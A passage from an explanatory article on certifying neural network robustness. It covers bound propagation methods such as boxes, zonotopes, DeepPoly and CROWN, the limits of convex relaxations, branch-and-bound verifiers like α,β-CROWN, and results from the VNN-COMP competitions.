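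DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which could otherwise turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and adds a term for other arithmetic errors. Reluplex and the algorithms by Weng and colleagues lack this protection, according to *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019).

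### Linear bounds and backward substitution

The 2019 paper introduced DeepPoly, which stores two numbers and two linear expressions for each neuron. The numbers are its lowest and highest possible values, and the expressions bound it from below and above in terms of earlier neurons. For an affine layer, both expressions are simply the layer's own formula, so nothing is lost. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, they are

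**λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1.**

The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above the line. The lower bound holds because λz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive.

To find a lower bound on the margin, the verifier starts from the margin's formula and works backwards through the network. It replaces each neuron with the neuron's lower-bound expression if its coefficient is positive, or its upper-bound expression if the coefficient is negative, until only the network's inputs are left.

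In the example, h₁ has the coefficient −1 and h₂ has the coefficient 2. The verifier therefore needs the upper expression for h₁, which is (z₁ + 1)/2 = 0.5z₁ + 0.5, and the lower expression for h₂, which is λz₂:

**m ≥ 0.6 − (0.5z₁ + 0.5) + 2λz₂ = 0.1 − 0.5z₁ + 2λz₂**

Replacing z₁ with x and z₂ with x − 0.5 gives

**m ≥ 0.1 − λ + (2λ − 0.5)x.**

This is a linear function of x, so its minimum is at one end of the range. The result depends on the slope λ:

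| Slope λ for h₂ | Lower bound as a function of x | Smallest value for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 − 0.5x | −0.4, at x = 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15, everywhere |
| 1 | −0.9 + 1.5x | −2.4, at x = −1 |

All three bounds are valid, but none proves that the network is robust. The best slope is 0.25. The next section explains why no method that bounds each neuron separately can improve on −0.15.

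DeepPoly uses a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. For h₂, the area is 0.5 with slope 0 and 1.5 with slope 1, so DeepPoly uses 0 and gets a bound of −0.4 on the margin. A slope of 0.25 would give a better bound despite its larger area of 0.75, because the area measures the error at one neuron, while the bound depends on how the errors of different neurons combine.

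A slope of 0.25 matches that of the upper line for h₂, so the two lines enclose exactly the parallelogram that DeepZ uses, and both methods arrive at −0.15. Fast-Lin, one of the two algorithms by Weng and colleagues, always gives the two lines the same slope. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) dropped this restriction in its verifier, CROWN, and obtained certified radii up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin. CROWN substitutes backwards as DeepPoly does. Both also work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, using other pairs of lines.

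The bound can be loose unless the verifier substitutes all the way back to the inputs. In the example with λ = 0.25, the expression before the last substitution is 0.1 − 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. Stopping there and using the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂ would give 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −1.15, which is worse than the result from boxes. One more substitution cancels x and gives −0.15.

In an example in the DeepPoly paper, one class scores between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a margin of at least 1 − 2 = −1, which is too low to prove robustness. DeepPoly instead treats the difference between the scores as a new neuron and substitutes backwards from it, so a neuron that contributes equally to both scores cancels out. The margin is then at least 1, which proves the network robust.

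Backward substitution also works for differently shaped perturbation sets. Suppose the final bound is c·x + d, where c is a vector with one coefficient per input, and the perturbation set contains everything within a distance ε of x₀. The smallest value is then

**c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖.**

‖c‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for a box, and the length of the vector c for a ball measured in straight-line distance. A verifier can therefore handle a ball of embeddings directly, whereas interval bound propagation must first enclose it in a box.

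### What each method costs

A natural unit of cost is one ordinary run of the network on a single input. The estimates below assume layers of similar size.

| Method | Stored for each neuron | Approximate cost in ordinary runs | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Two numbers | Two | −0.4 |
| Zonotopes | A centre and one coefficient per noise symbol | One per noise symbol | −0.15 |
| Linear bounds | Two numbers and two linear expressions | One per neuron | −0.4 with slope 0, −0.15 with slope 0.25 |

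Zonotopes take more computation in later layers, because every unstable neuron adds a symbol. The seven-word film review from the first section would start with up to 350 symbols, one for each number in its embeddings. Linear bounds take a lot of computation because, for each neuron, the verifier has to substitute back through all the earlier layers to find out whether the neuron is unstable and which lines to use. DeepPoly can save time by stopping the substitution early for some neurons, but the resulting bounds are looser.

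Even so, these methods can handle fairly large networks. DeepZ took 133 seconds on average to analyse an image classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, and CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000. These times come from different machines and problems, so they do not show which method is faster.

The verifier keeps the amount of computation manageable by storing only one lower line for each neuron. Both 0 and z are valid lower bounds for ReLU(z), and using them together would be more precise. But if an expression contained 20 neurons with two lower lines each, a single substitution would turn it into 2²⁰ expressions, more than a million. Analysis with general polyhedra has this kind of growth.

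*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calls the propagation of bounds "a key ingredient in state-of-the-art neural network verification methods". Researchers have also extended linear bounds to transformers, the networks behind today's language models (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*).

### The verified radius of the example

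The imprecision also limits the verified radius. Suppose x may lie anywhere within a distance r of 0. For r between 0.5 and 1, the same calculations give these lower bounds on the margin:

| Method | Lower bound on m | Verified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, or linear bounds with slope 0 | 0.6 − r | 0.6 |
| Zonotope | 0.25/r − 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Linear bounds with slope 0.25 | 0.35 − 0.5r | 0.7 |

Each method proves robustness for every radius below the value in the last column. The zonotope now does slightly worse than the linear bounds because its slope depends on r and equals 0.25 only when r = 1.

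The true margin never falls below 0.1, however far x moves from 0. It stays at 0.6 for every negative x and rises as x increases past 0.5. The maximal safe radius is therefore infinite, while the largest of these verified radii is 0.7.

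## Why does a sound method fail to prove things that are true?

The example network in the previous section has a margin of at least 0.1 for every input, yet boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds all returned "unknown" when x ranged from −1 to 1. Its margin is m = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). Each method allowed for pairs of h₁ and h₂ that no input produces, and some of those pairs give a negative margin.

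### Lost relations between neurons

A box stores a separate range for each neuron, so it does not record how neurons vary together. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with the expression x − x, which is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic subtracts the range from itself and returns −1 to 1. The example network's bound of −0.4 has the same cause.

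Interval analysis loses more or less precision depending on how the network computes its function. The same paper describes two networks that both output 1 when x is negative, 0 when x is above 1, and 1 − x in between. For x from 0 to 1, the true outputs range from 0 to 1. Interval analysis finds exactly this range for one network but gives a range from 0 to 1.5 for the other.

Zonotopes and linear bounds preserve these relations in affine layers, so their errors start at the unstable neurons.

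### The triangle

Fast verifiers replace the graph of an unstable ReLU with a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u), where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input z. The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with corners at these three points. Each of its sides corresponds to one inequality:

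**h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).**

The graph forms two sides of the triangle, and the rest of the triangle is error. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −ul/(u − l). The area of the triangle is −ul/2, so it quadruples if both bounds double. DeepPoly's region for a neuron is larger because it keeps only one of the two lower sides, and DeepZ's parallelogram is larger still.

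In the example, z₁ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle for the first neuron allows h₁ to be as large as (x + 1)/2. At x = 0.5 that is 0.75, although the true value is 0.5. The triangle for the second neuron allows h₂ to be 0 there, which is its true value. These values give a margin of 0.6 − 0.75 + 2 × 0 = −0.15.

No other point in the two triangles has a lower margin. For smaller x, the limit on h₁ is lower, and for larger x, h₂ must be at least x − 0.5 and counts double. The linear bounds with a slope of 0.25 already reached −0.15, and no convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately can improve on that bound. The triangles also match these linear bounds on narrower ranges of x, so 0.7 is the largest radius such a method can verify.

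### How errors grow from layer to layer

Suppose the example network had another layer that applied a ReLU to m. The true range of m is 0.1 to 0.6, so this neuron would always be on and would need no relaxation. But the two triangles only bound m between −0.15 and 1.1, so a verifier would have to treat the neuron as unstable and add a third triangle, with an error of up to 1.1 × 0.15/1.25 = 0.132.

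Salman, Yang and colleagues warn in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that this effect can be a problem for very deep networks and for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Liu and colleagues explain that transformers add another source of error because their attention layers multiply uncertain numbers together.

The box around a layer's inputs also adds to the triangle's error, because l and u bound each neuron separately. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this error "geometric loss" in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. They distinguish it from "functional loss", which comes from bounding the activation functions over the enlarged set. Geometric loss is especially large for perturbation sets defined by straight-line distance. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional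 ball are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or ten times as far for a layer of 100 neurons.

An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, reduced this loss by intersecting the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. But multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that contains a thin, tilted one can be much wider. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape and adjust the linear bounds to it. On five image classifiers, they raised verified accuracy, the share of test images with a proven correct label, by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. The networks were the same, so the earlier methods had failed to prove many properties that were true.

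### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues asked how much a verifier can gain by making better use of the triangles. Their framework covers methods that relax each activation function separately, including interval bound propagation, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. For ReLU networks with a convex perturbation set, none of these methods can give a better bound than a solver that finds the exact smallest margin the triangles allow. The same limit applies to verifiers that use Lagrangian duality, which turns the search for the smallest margin into a search for the largest lower bound on it.

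To find out how much this limit matters in practice, they computed the best possible triangle bounds by solving linear programs for the upper and lower bounds of every hidden neuron, and then for the margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

The table shows results for small classifiers of handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong, either unchanged or after some permitted change. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit calculated this error, giving a range where it could not settle every image. The last column is calculated from the two before it. If at most 34.37% of images are not robust, but the triangles leave 61.59% unproved, then at least 27.22% are robust without a proof.

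| Training method and largest change per pixel | Unproved by a faster method | Unproved by the best triangle bounds | Robust error from the exact solver | Robust but unproved by triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 10.16% to 13.48% | At least 12.93% |
| On attacked images, 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25% to 34.37% | At least 27.22% |
| For easy verification, 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 2.79% |

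The extra computation reduced the unproved share in every case, but most of the gap remained for the first two networks. The third network was trained with the same kind of relaxation used to verify it, and the triangles then left few of its robust images unproved.

The team also compared radii, using only ten images from each of two datasets. On the digits, the attack distance was typically 1.5 to 5 times the verified radius for networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times the verified radius for networks trained for easy verification. On small colour photographs, it was between 1.5 and 2 times the verified radius for all networks. Part of each gap may come from the attack, since a better search might have found a closer counterexample.

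### What intervals can never prove

Interval analysis has a stricter limit, which no choice of network can remove. Take the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, and require a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. The network

**f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|**

does this, and it is robust around each point for every radius below 1. Around 0, however, interval analysis finds only that each ReLU lies between 0 and r. Its lower bound is therefore 1 − 2r, which proves robustness only for radii below 0.5.

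*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows interval analysis to prove robustness around all three points for every radius below 1. Such a network would have to output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its output would be positive just inside these points and negative just outside. The paper showed that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, interval analysis of some slightly smaller interval between them gives a range that still includes that output. The computed range for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 would therefore include 0, so interval analysis could not prove that the output is positive there.

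The theorem requires proofs for all radii up to half the distance between neighbouring points. If a smaller radius α is enough, Mirman and colleagues prove a result only for networks with one hidden layer. They place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and show that interval analysis cannot verify any one-hidden-layer network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points when α = 0.5. Such a network can still be robust around all of them, and the paper gives a formula for building one.

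The triangle relaxation gives a tighter lower bound on 1 − |x|. It bounds ReLU(x) above by (x + r)/2 and ReLU(−x) above by (−x + r)/2. These add up to r, so the lower bound is 1 − r, which is exact.

### Which functions have an exact analysis?

Baader, Müller and colleagues studied this question in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) for functions made of straight pieces, the kind that ReLU networks compute. They call an analysis precise if its upper and lower bounds are exact for every box of inputs. The table shows, for functions of a single input, whether every function of a given type can be computed by at least one network with a precise analysis. A monotone function never changes direction, and a convex one only bends upwards.

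| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | All piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| All neurons of a layer together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The triangle result for convex functions also covers functions that only bend downwards, such as 1 − |x|. The example network's margin bends down at x = 0 and up at x = 0.5, so it belongs in the last column.

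With two inputs, the triangle gives too high an upper bound even for the larger of two numbers, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs range from 0 to 1, x − y ranges from −1 to 1. Under the triangle, the ReLU can be as large as (x − y + 1)/2, so the output can reach (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1, and evaluating the function at that same point is enough to find it, because max(x, y) never decreases when an input grows.

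Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. Any such network has a small region around some point with x = y where every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on the line x = y. Within that region, a single ReLU of x − y plus a linear term can replace the whole network without making the analysis less precise. The network above is the only one of this form that computes the maximum, and its analysis is not precise.

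A verifier can prove robustness with any lower bound on the margin that is above zero, even an inexact one. Proofs are therefore still possible under these results when the true margin is larger than the error in the bound.

### A different network for the same function

The example network also has an equivalent that interval analysis can verify:

**m = 0.1 + ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)) + ReLU(x − 0.5).**

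For negative x this gives 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. From 0 to 0.5 it gives 0.6 − x, and above 0.5 it gives x − 0.4, as before. But the formula now adds the two outer ReLUs, neither of which can be negative, so interval bounds are enough to prove that the margin is at least 0.1 for every x.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) showed that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed region and every tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network for which interval analysis gives the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region, to within δ. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*.

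This does not contradict the impossibility result for three points. For any given radius below 1, such as 0.99, there is a network that can be verified with intervals at that radius, but no single network can be verified this way at every radius below 1.

The theorem is of little use for a network that is already trained. Its proof divides the function's range into thin slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid of inputs. With ten grid points for each of the 350 numbers in the seven-word film review, the grid would have 10³⁵⁰ points. The construction also requires knowing how large the function is on each grid cell, which is close to what a verifier is meant to compute. In the small example, the rewriting was easy only because the formula for the margin was already known.

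Wang and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about complexity classes, there is no efficient way to turn a robust network into one that can be verified using intervals. This is because, for a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, finding the output range to within any fixed tolerance below one half is harder than an NP-complete problem. Even with such a replacement, a proof about it would apply to the original only after a further proof that the two networks differ by less than the verified margin.

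### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier can also leave the network unchanged and use a tighter relaxation. In the original form of the example, h₁ never exceeds h₂ by more than 0.5, because the second neuron starts to rise at x = 0.5 and then rises as fast as the first. Adding the inequality h₁ ≤ h₂ + 0.5 to the two triangles excludes the pair h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0. The margin is then at least 0.6 − (h₂ + 0.5) + 2h₂ = 0.1 + h₂, which proves that the network is robust.

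Relaxing a single neuron more carefully can also help. The triangle treats the neuron's input z as one number, although z is a weighted sum of several numbers with known ranges. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a relaxation that uses these separate numbers and gives tighter bounds than the triangle. For example, when x and y both lie between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y. Since max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), the output is at most y + 1 − y = 1, which is the exact bound.

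Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore relax only a small selection of neurons jointly and treat the rest separately. On classifiers of handwritten digits, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems with this method than its basic version did, in 17% less time.

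Joint relaxations can also fail to prove a true bound. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first part of a network can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair (u₁, u₂) that can occur. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the result is 0. Even the best joint relaxation of each whole layer therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0.

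For any bounded, flat-sided convex set of inputs and any error size, Mao and colleagues construct a ReLU network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is off by at least that much. The problem remains even if a verifier always relaxes 90% of the layers together, because adding enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged can separate the two critical parts of the network so that no group of layers spans both. They also formalised the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

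Like the hardness results, the theorem relies on networks built to cause failure, and it does not establish how large the error is on a trained text classifier. It does show that a convex relaxation cannot be a complete verifier unless it covers all the layers at once. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports that computing the tightest such relaxation for a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues show that layer-by-layer relaxations can still give exact bounds if the verifier divides the perturbation set into suitable pieces and bounds each piece separately.

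## How much precision can more computation buy back?

A bound that is too loose for a whole perturbation set is often tight enough for each half of it. In a smaller region every neuron has a narrower range, so some unstable neurons become stable and the triangles of the others shrink. Branch and bound uses this effect. It applies a fast bounding method to the whole problem, splits the problem into cases if the bound fails, and keeps splitting only the cases where the bound still fails.

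### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open regions, which at first contains only the perturbation set. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a region from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, the region is safe and needs no more work.
2. If the bound is zero or negative, search the region for a counterexample. If the search finds one, stop and return it.
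3. If the search finds nothing, split the region in two and put both parts on the list.

An empty list means "verified". If the time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

A split can halve the range of one input or separate the two states of an unstable neuron. In the second case, one branch contains the inputs that turn the neuron off and the other contains those that turn it on. The neuron is linear in each branch, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it with a triangle. The number of branches can still grow exponentially, but a bound that proves the property high up in the tree also proves it for every on/off pattern below.

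Which neuron is split affects how soon this happens. Shmuel and Katz describe a common rule, which is to estimate, with little computation, the new bound for every possible split and pick the neuron with the largest expected improvement.

### One split of the example network

The example network from the previous sections has the margin m = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x between −1 and 1. Splitting the first neuron divides this range at x = 0.

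For x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and the margin is exactly 0.6. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron is on, so h₁ = x and only the second neuron is unstable. Its lower line λ(x − 0.5) gives

**m ≥ 0.6 − x + 2λ(x − 0.5) = 0.6 − λ + (2λ − 1)x.**

With λ = 0.5, the x cancels and the bound is 0.1. Both branches have a positive margin, which proves the network robust.

| Method | No split | Branch x ≤ 0 | Branch x ≥ 0 |
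|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Linear bounds with DeepPoly's slopes | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Linear bounds with the best slope | −0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

DeepPoly allows only the slopes 0 and 1, so it has to split the second neuron as well. Boxes need even more splits. If the verifier keeps halving the range of x wherever the bound fails, it ends up with six pieces, and the smallest ones lie just above x = 0.5, where the true margin is lowest. A looser bounding method needs less computation per region but leaves more regions to bound.

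### When the search is certain to finish

Neuron splitting is complete for ReLU networks if the perturbation set has flat sides, because there are finitely many on/off patterns and a linear program gives the exact answer once every neuron's state is fixed. That program must include the conditions that define the branch. In the example, the margin with both neurons on is x − 0.4, which has a minimum of −1.4 over the full range of x but 0.1 under the branch's condition x ≥ 0.5. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' description of PyRAT, a French verifier based on zonotopes, as complete for ReLU networks in this sense.

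Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no linear pieces, so splitting a neuron's range makes the relaxation tighter but never exact. The argument that relies on finitely many patterns therefore doesn't apply to them.

Splitting the inputs into smaller regions still decides most cases, if the bounds approach the true values as the regions shrink. If the smallest margin is positive, the bounds on small enough regions are positive too. If some margin is negative, a fine enough search will find a counterexample. But if the smallest margin is exactly zero, the search may never end.

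In practice, the number of inputs is the bigger obstacle. Halving the range of every input once produces 32 regions for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs. It produces about a billion for a chatbot classifier with 30 inputs, and about 2 × 10¹⁰⁵ for the seven-word film review, which has 350. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### What α,β-CROWN combines

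α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, joins CROWN's linear bounds to branch and bound. It runs on graphics processors, which can bound many branches at once. The two Greek letters stand for two sets of numbers that it optimises.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the tool can adjust the slopes step by step to raise the bound, and stop at any point. After the split at x = 0, the best slope for the example's second neuron rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so it is worth optimising the slopes again in each branch.

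The β values bring in the conditions created by splits. In the example, a split simply shortens the range of x. In a real network, a condition on a neuron deep inside usually doesn't correspond to a smaller box of inputs, and bound propagation alone would ignore it. The tool therefore adds the condition to the bound, multiplied by a number β that is at least zero. When both neurons of the example are on, 0.5 − x is never positive, so adding a multiple of it can only lower the margin:

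**m ≥ x − 0.4 + β(0.5 − x).**

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.1 for every x. The verifier gets the correct bound for the branch while still working with the full range from −1 to 1.

Other components tighten the relaxation with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude only impossible points. The inequality h₁ ≤ h₂ + 0.5 from the previous section is an example. A component called BICCOS derives cutting planes from branches that the search has already closed. In the example, the first neuron cannot be off while the second is on, because x would have to be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. If a₁ and a₂ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", this becomes the inequality a₂ ≤ a₁.

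NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses such dead ends differently, through conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from programs that solve logic problems like 3-SAT. After a branch fails, the verifier stores the reason as a clause, here "neuron 1 is on or neuron 2 is off". Whenever a later branch turns neuron 1 off, the verifier can use the clause to turn neuron 2 off without splitting on it.

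For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also hand the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, a general program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron with input z between l and u gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and the inequalities

**0 ≤ h ≤ ua and z ≤ h ≤ z − l(1 − a).**

The inequalities force h to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. The solver itself branches on these variables. If a can take values between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe exactly the triangle from the previous section. Tight values of l and u therefore make the solver faster, and α,β-CROWN computes them first with optimised slopes.

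### Using each bound more fully

A bound that fails to prove the property over the whole region can still prove it on part of the region. In the unsplit example, linear bounds with slope 0 give m ≥ 0.1 − 0.5x. This bound is negative at x = 1 but positive for every x below 0.2, so a verifier can discard those values. On the remaining range the first neuron is always on, and a slope of 0.5 proves the property without any split.

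In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of regions in this way and tightens the bounds inside the network. According to the team's description, published by Kaulen and colleagues, the method reduced both the problem's size and the total running time by more than 50% when the task was to prove that neural controllers are stable.

The partial multi-neuron relaxation by Shmuel and Katz (2026) does some branching before the main search starts. It selects two or three neurons using a rule adapted from those for choosing splits. It then bounds a combination of their values for each pattern of on and off states and keeps the loosest bound, which holds for every pattern. In the example, the largest value of h₁ − h₂ is 0 with both neurons off, 0.5 with only the first on, and 0.5 with both on. The second neuron can't be on alone, so h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5, which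 is the inequality used to prove the example robust in the previous section.

Most of Marabou's 49% gain, from 202 to 301 of 344 problems, came from a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where it solved 98 of 100 problems instead of 33. When Marabou applied the joint relaxation to nearly all neurons, it solved only 94 of the 344 problems, and none on that network, because computing the extra inequalities used up the limit of almost four hours per problem. The partial method also slowed Marabou down on many problems it could already solve quickly. More precise bounds save time overall only if they reduce branching enough to make up for the time spent computing them.

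### The competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared such tools every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems with time limits, and the organisers run the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, so the results reflect how the tools perform when experts configure them.

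A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Usually nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply an input that changes the output.

α,β-CROWN won the 2025 main track, which had 16 benchmarks, with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4). Ladner and colleagues report that it won again in July 2026, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points on 24 benchmarks. The table gives the share of individual problems that each selected tool solved.

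| Tool | Place in 2025 | Solved in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 95% | 1 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 3 | 78% | 3 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 90% | 4 | 78% |
| NNV | 5 | 41% | 5 | 59% |
| CORA | 4 | 69% | 6 | 53% |

The two years are not directly comparable because in 2026 seven benchmarks moved up from a secondary track and one was new. The text benchmark, safeNLP, also strongly affects these shares because it supplied 1,080 problems each year, out of 2,699 in 2025 and 3,373 in 2026.

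Vibecheck came second in its first year, with 2,278.6 points and no incorrect results in the main track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the techniques described above, including zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound.

One benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas, the logic puzzles used in the hardness proofs, as ReLU networks. It has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 problems. Two others, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 robust cases. These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, which concern how solving time grows with the size of the formula.

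### What branching adds

The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN's bounds with fixed and with optimised slopes, and does no branching. Comparing its proofs with those of α,β-CROWN gives a rough measure of what branching and the other refinements contribute.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
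|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 0 | 127 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because the benchmark leaves out images that CROWN can verify without branching. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so it may have completed fewer proofs on the larger networks.

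The safeNLP classifiers are tiny, each with 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, or about 4,000 parameters. The ReLUs can still have up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, on/off patterns. Yet α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems in both 2025 and 2026, within the limit of 20 seconds each. In 2025 it proved 433 regions safe and found counterexamples in 647. In 2026, with a new random selection, it proved 418 safe and found counterexamples in 662. Vibecheck also solved every problem in 2026, while PyRAT solved 97%.

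α,β-CROWN settled every case, so we know exactly how much the incomplete method, SuperSimple, missed. SuperSimple verified 161 of the 418 robust regions, or 39%, and branching recovered the other 61%. SuperSimple's attack also found all 662 counterexamples, so every problem SuperSimple left undecided was a true property that its bounds were too loose to prove.

More computation could not verify any more of the 1,080 regions, since the 61% left unverified contain points where the label changes. The proofs also cover only the small classifier. A much larger language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a vector, and the benchmark takes those vectors as given.

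### Size and difficulty

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table shows the share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
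| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

VGGNet16, an image classifier, could be included despite its 138 million parameters because its perturbation sets are manageable. The benchmark has only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, ranging from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel affects few neurons in the early layers, and many of those keep their state if the change is small. When nearly all neurons are stable in this way, the network is almost linear over the region, so verifying it takes little branching, however many weights it has.

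The Relusplitter benchmark shows the reverse effect by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these problems and PyRAT solved 35%.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but every input value may change by up to 1/255 of its range. Their attention layers also contain softmax and products of uncertain numbers, so splitting ReLUs does not make these layers linear. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers limited the models to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler component. They also left out images that an attack could break or that basic linear bounds could verify, so the share of problems solved describes only the harder cases. In 2026, the tool ACT answered "verified"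 on all 200 problems and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. However, ten of its results on two other benchmarks were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, so its score is weak evidence that all 200 properties are true.

Even for ReLU networks trained to be easy to verify, the last few proofs can take a lot of computation. The problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided after 1,000 seconds, mentioned in the first section, were spread unevenly over the six image classifiers. It left 6.6% of problems undecided on one classifier of small photographs and 14.3% on a wider version of the same network. On another pair, trained to withstand input changes four times as large, it left about 1.3% undecided at both widths.

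## How are word changes turned into regions that a verifier can check?

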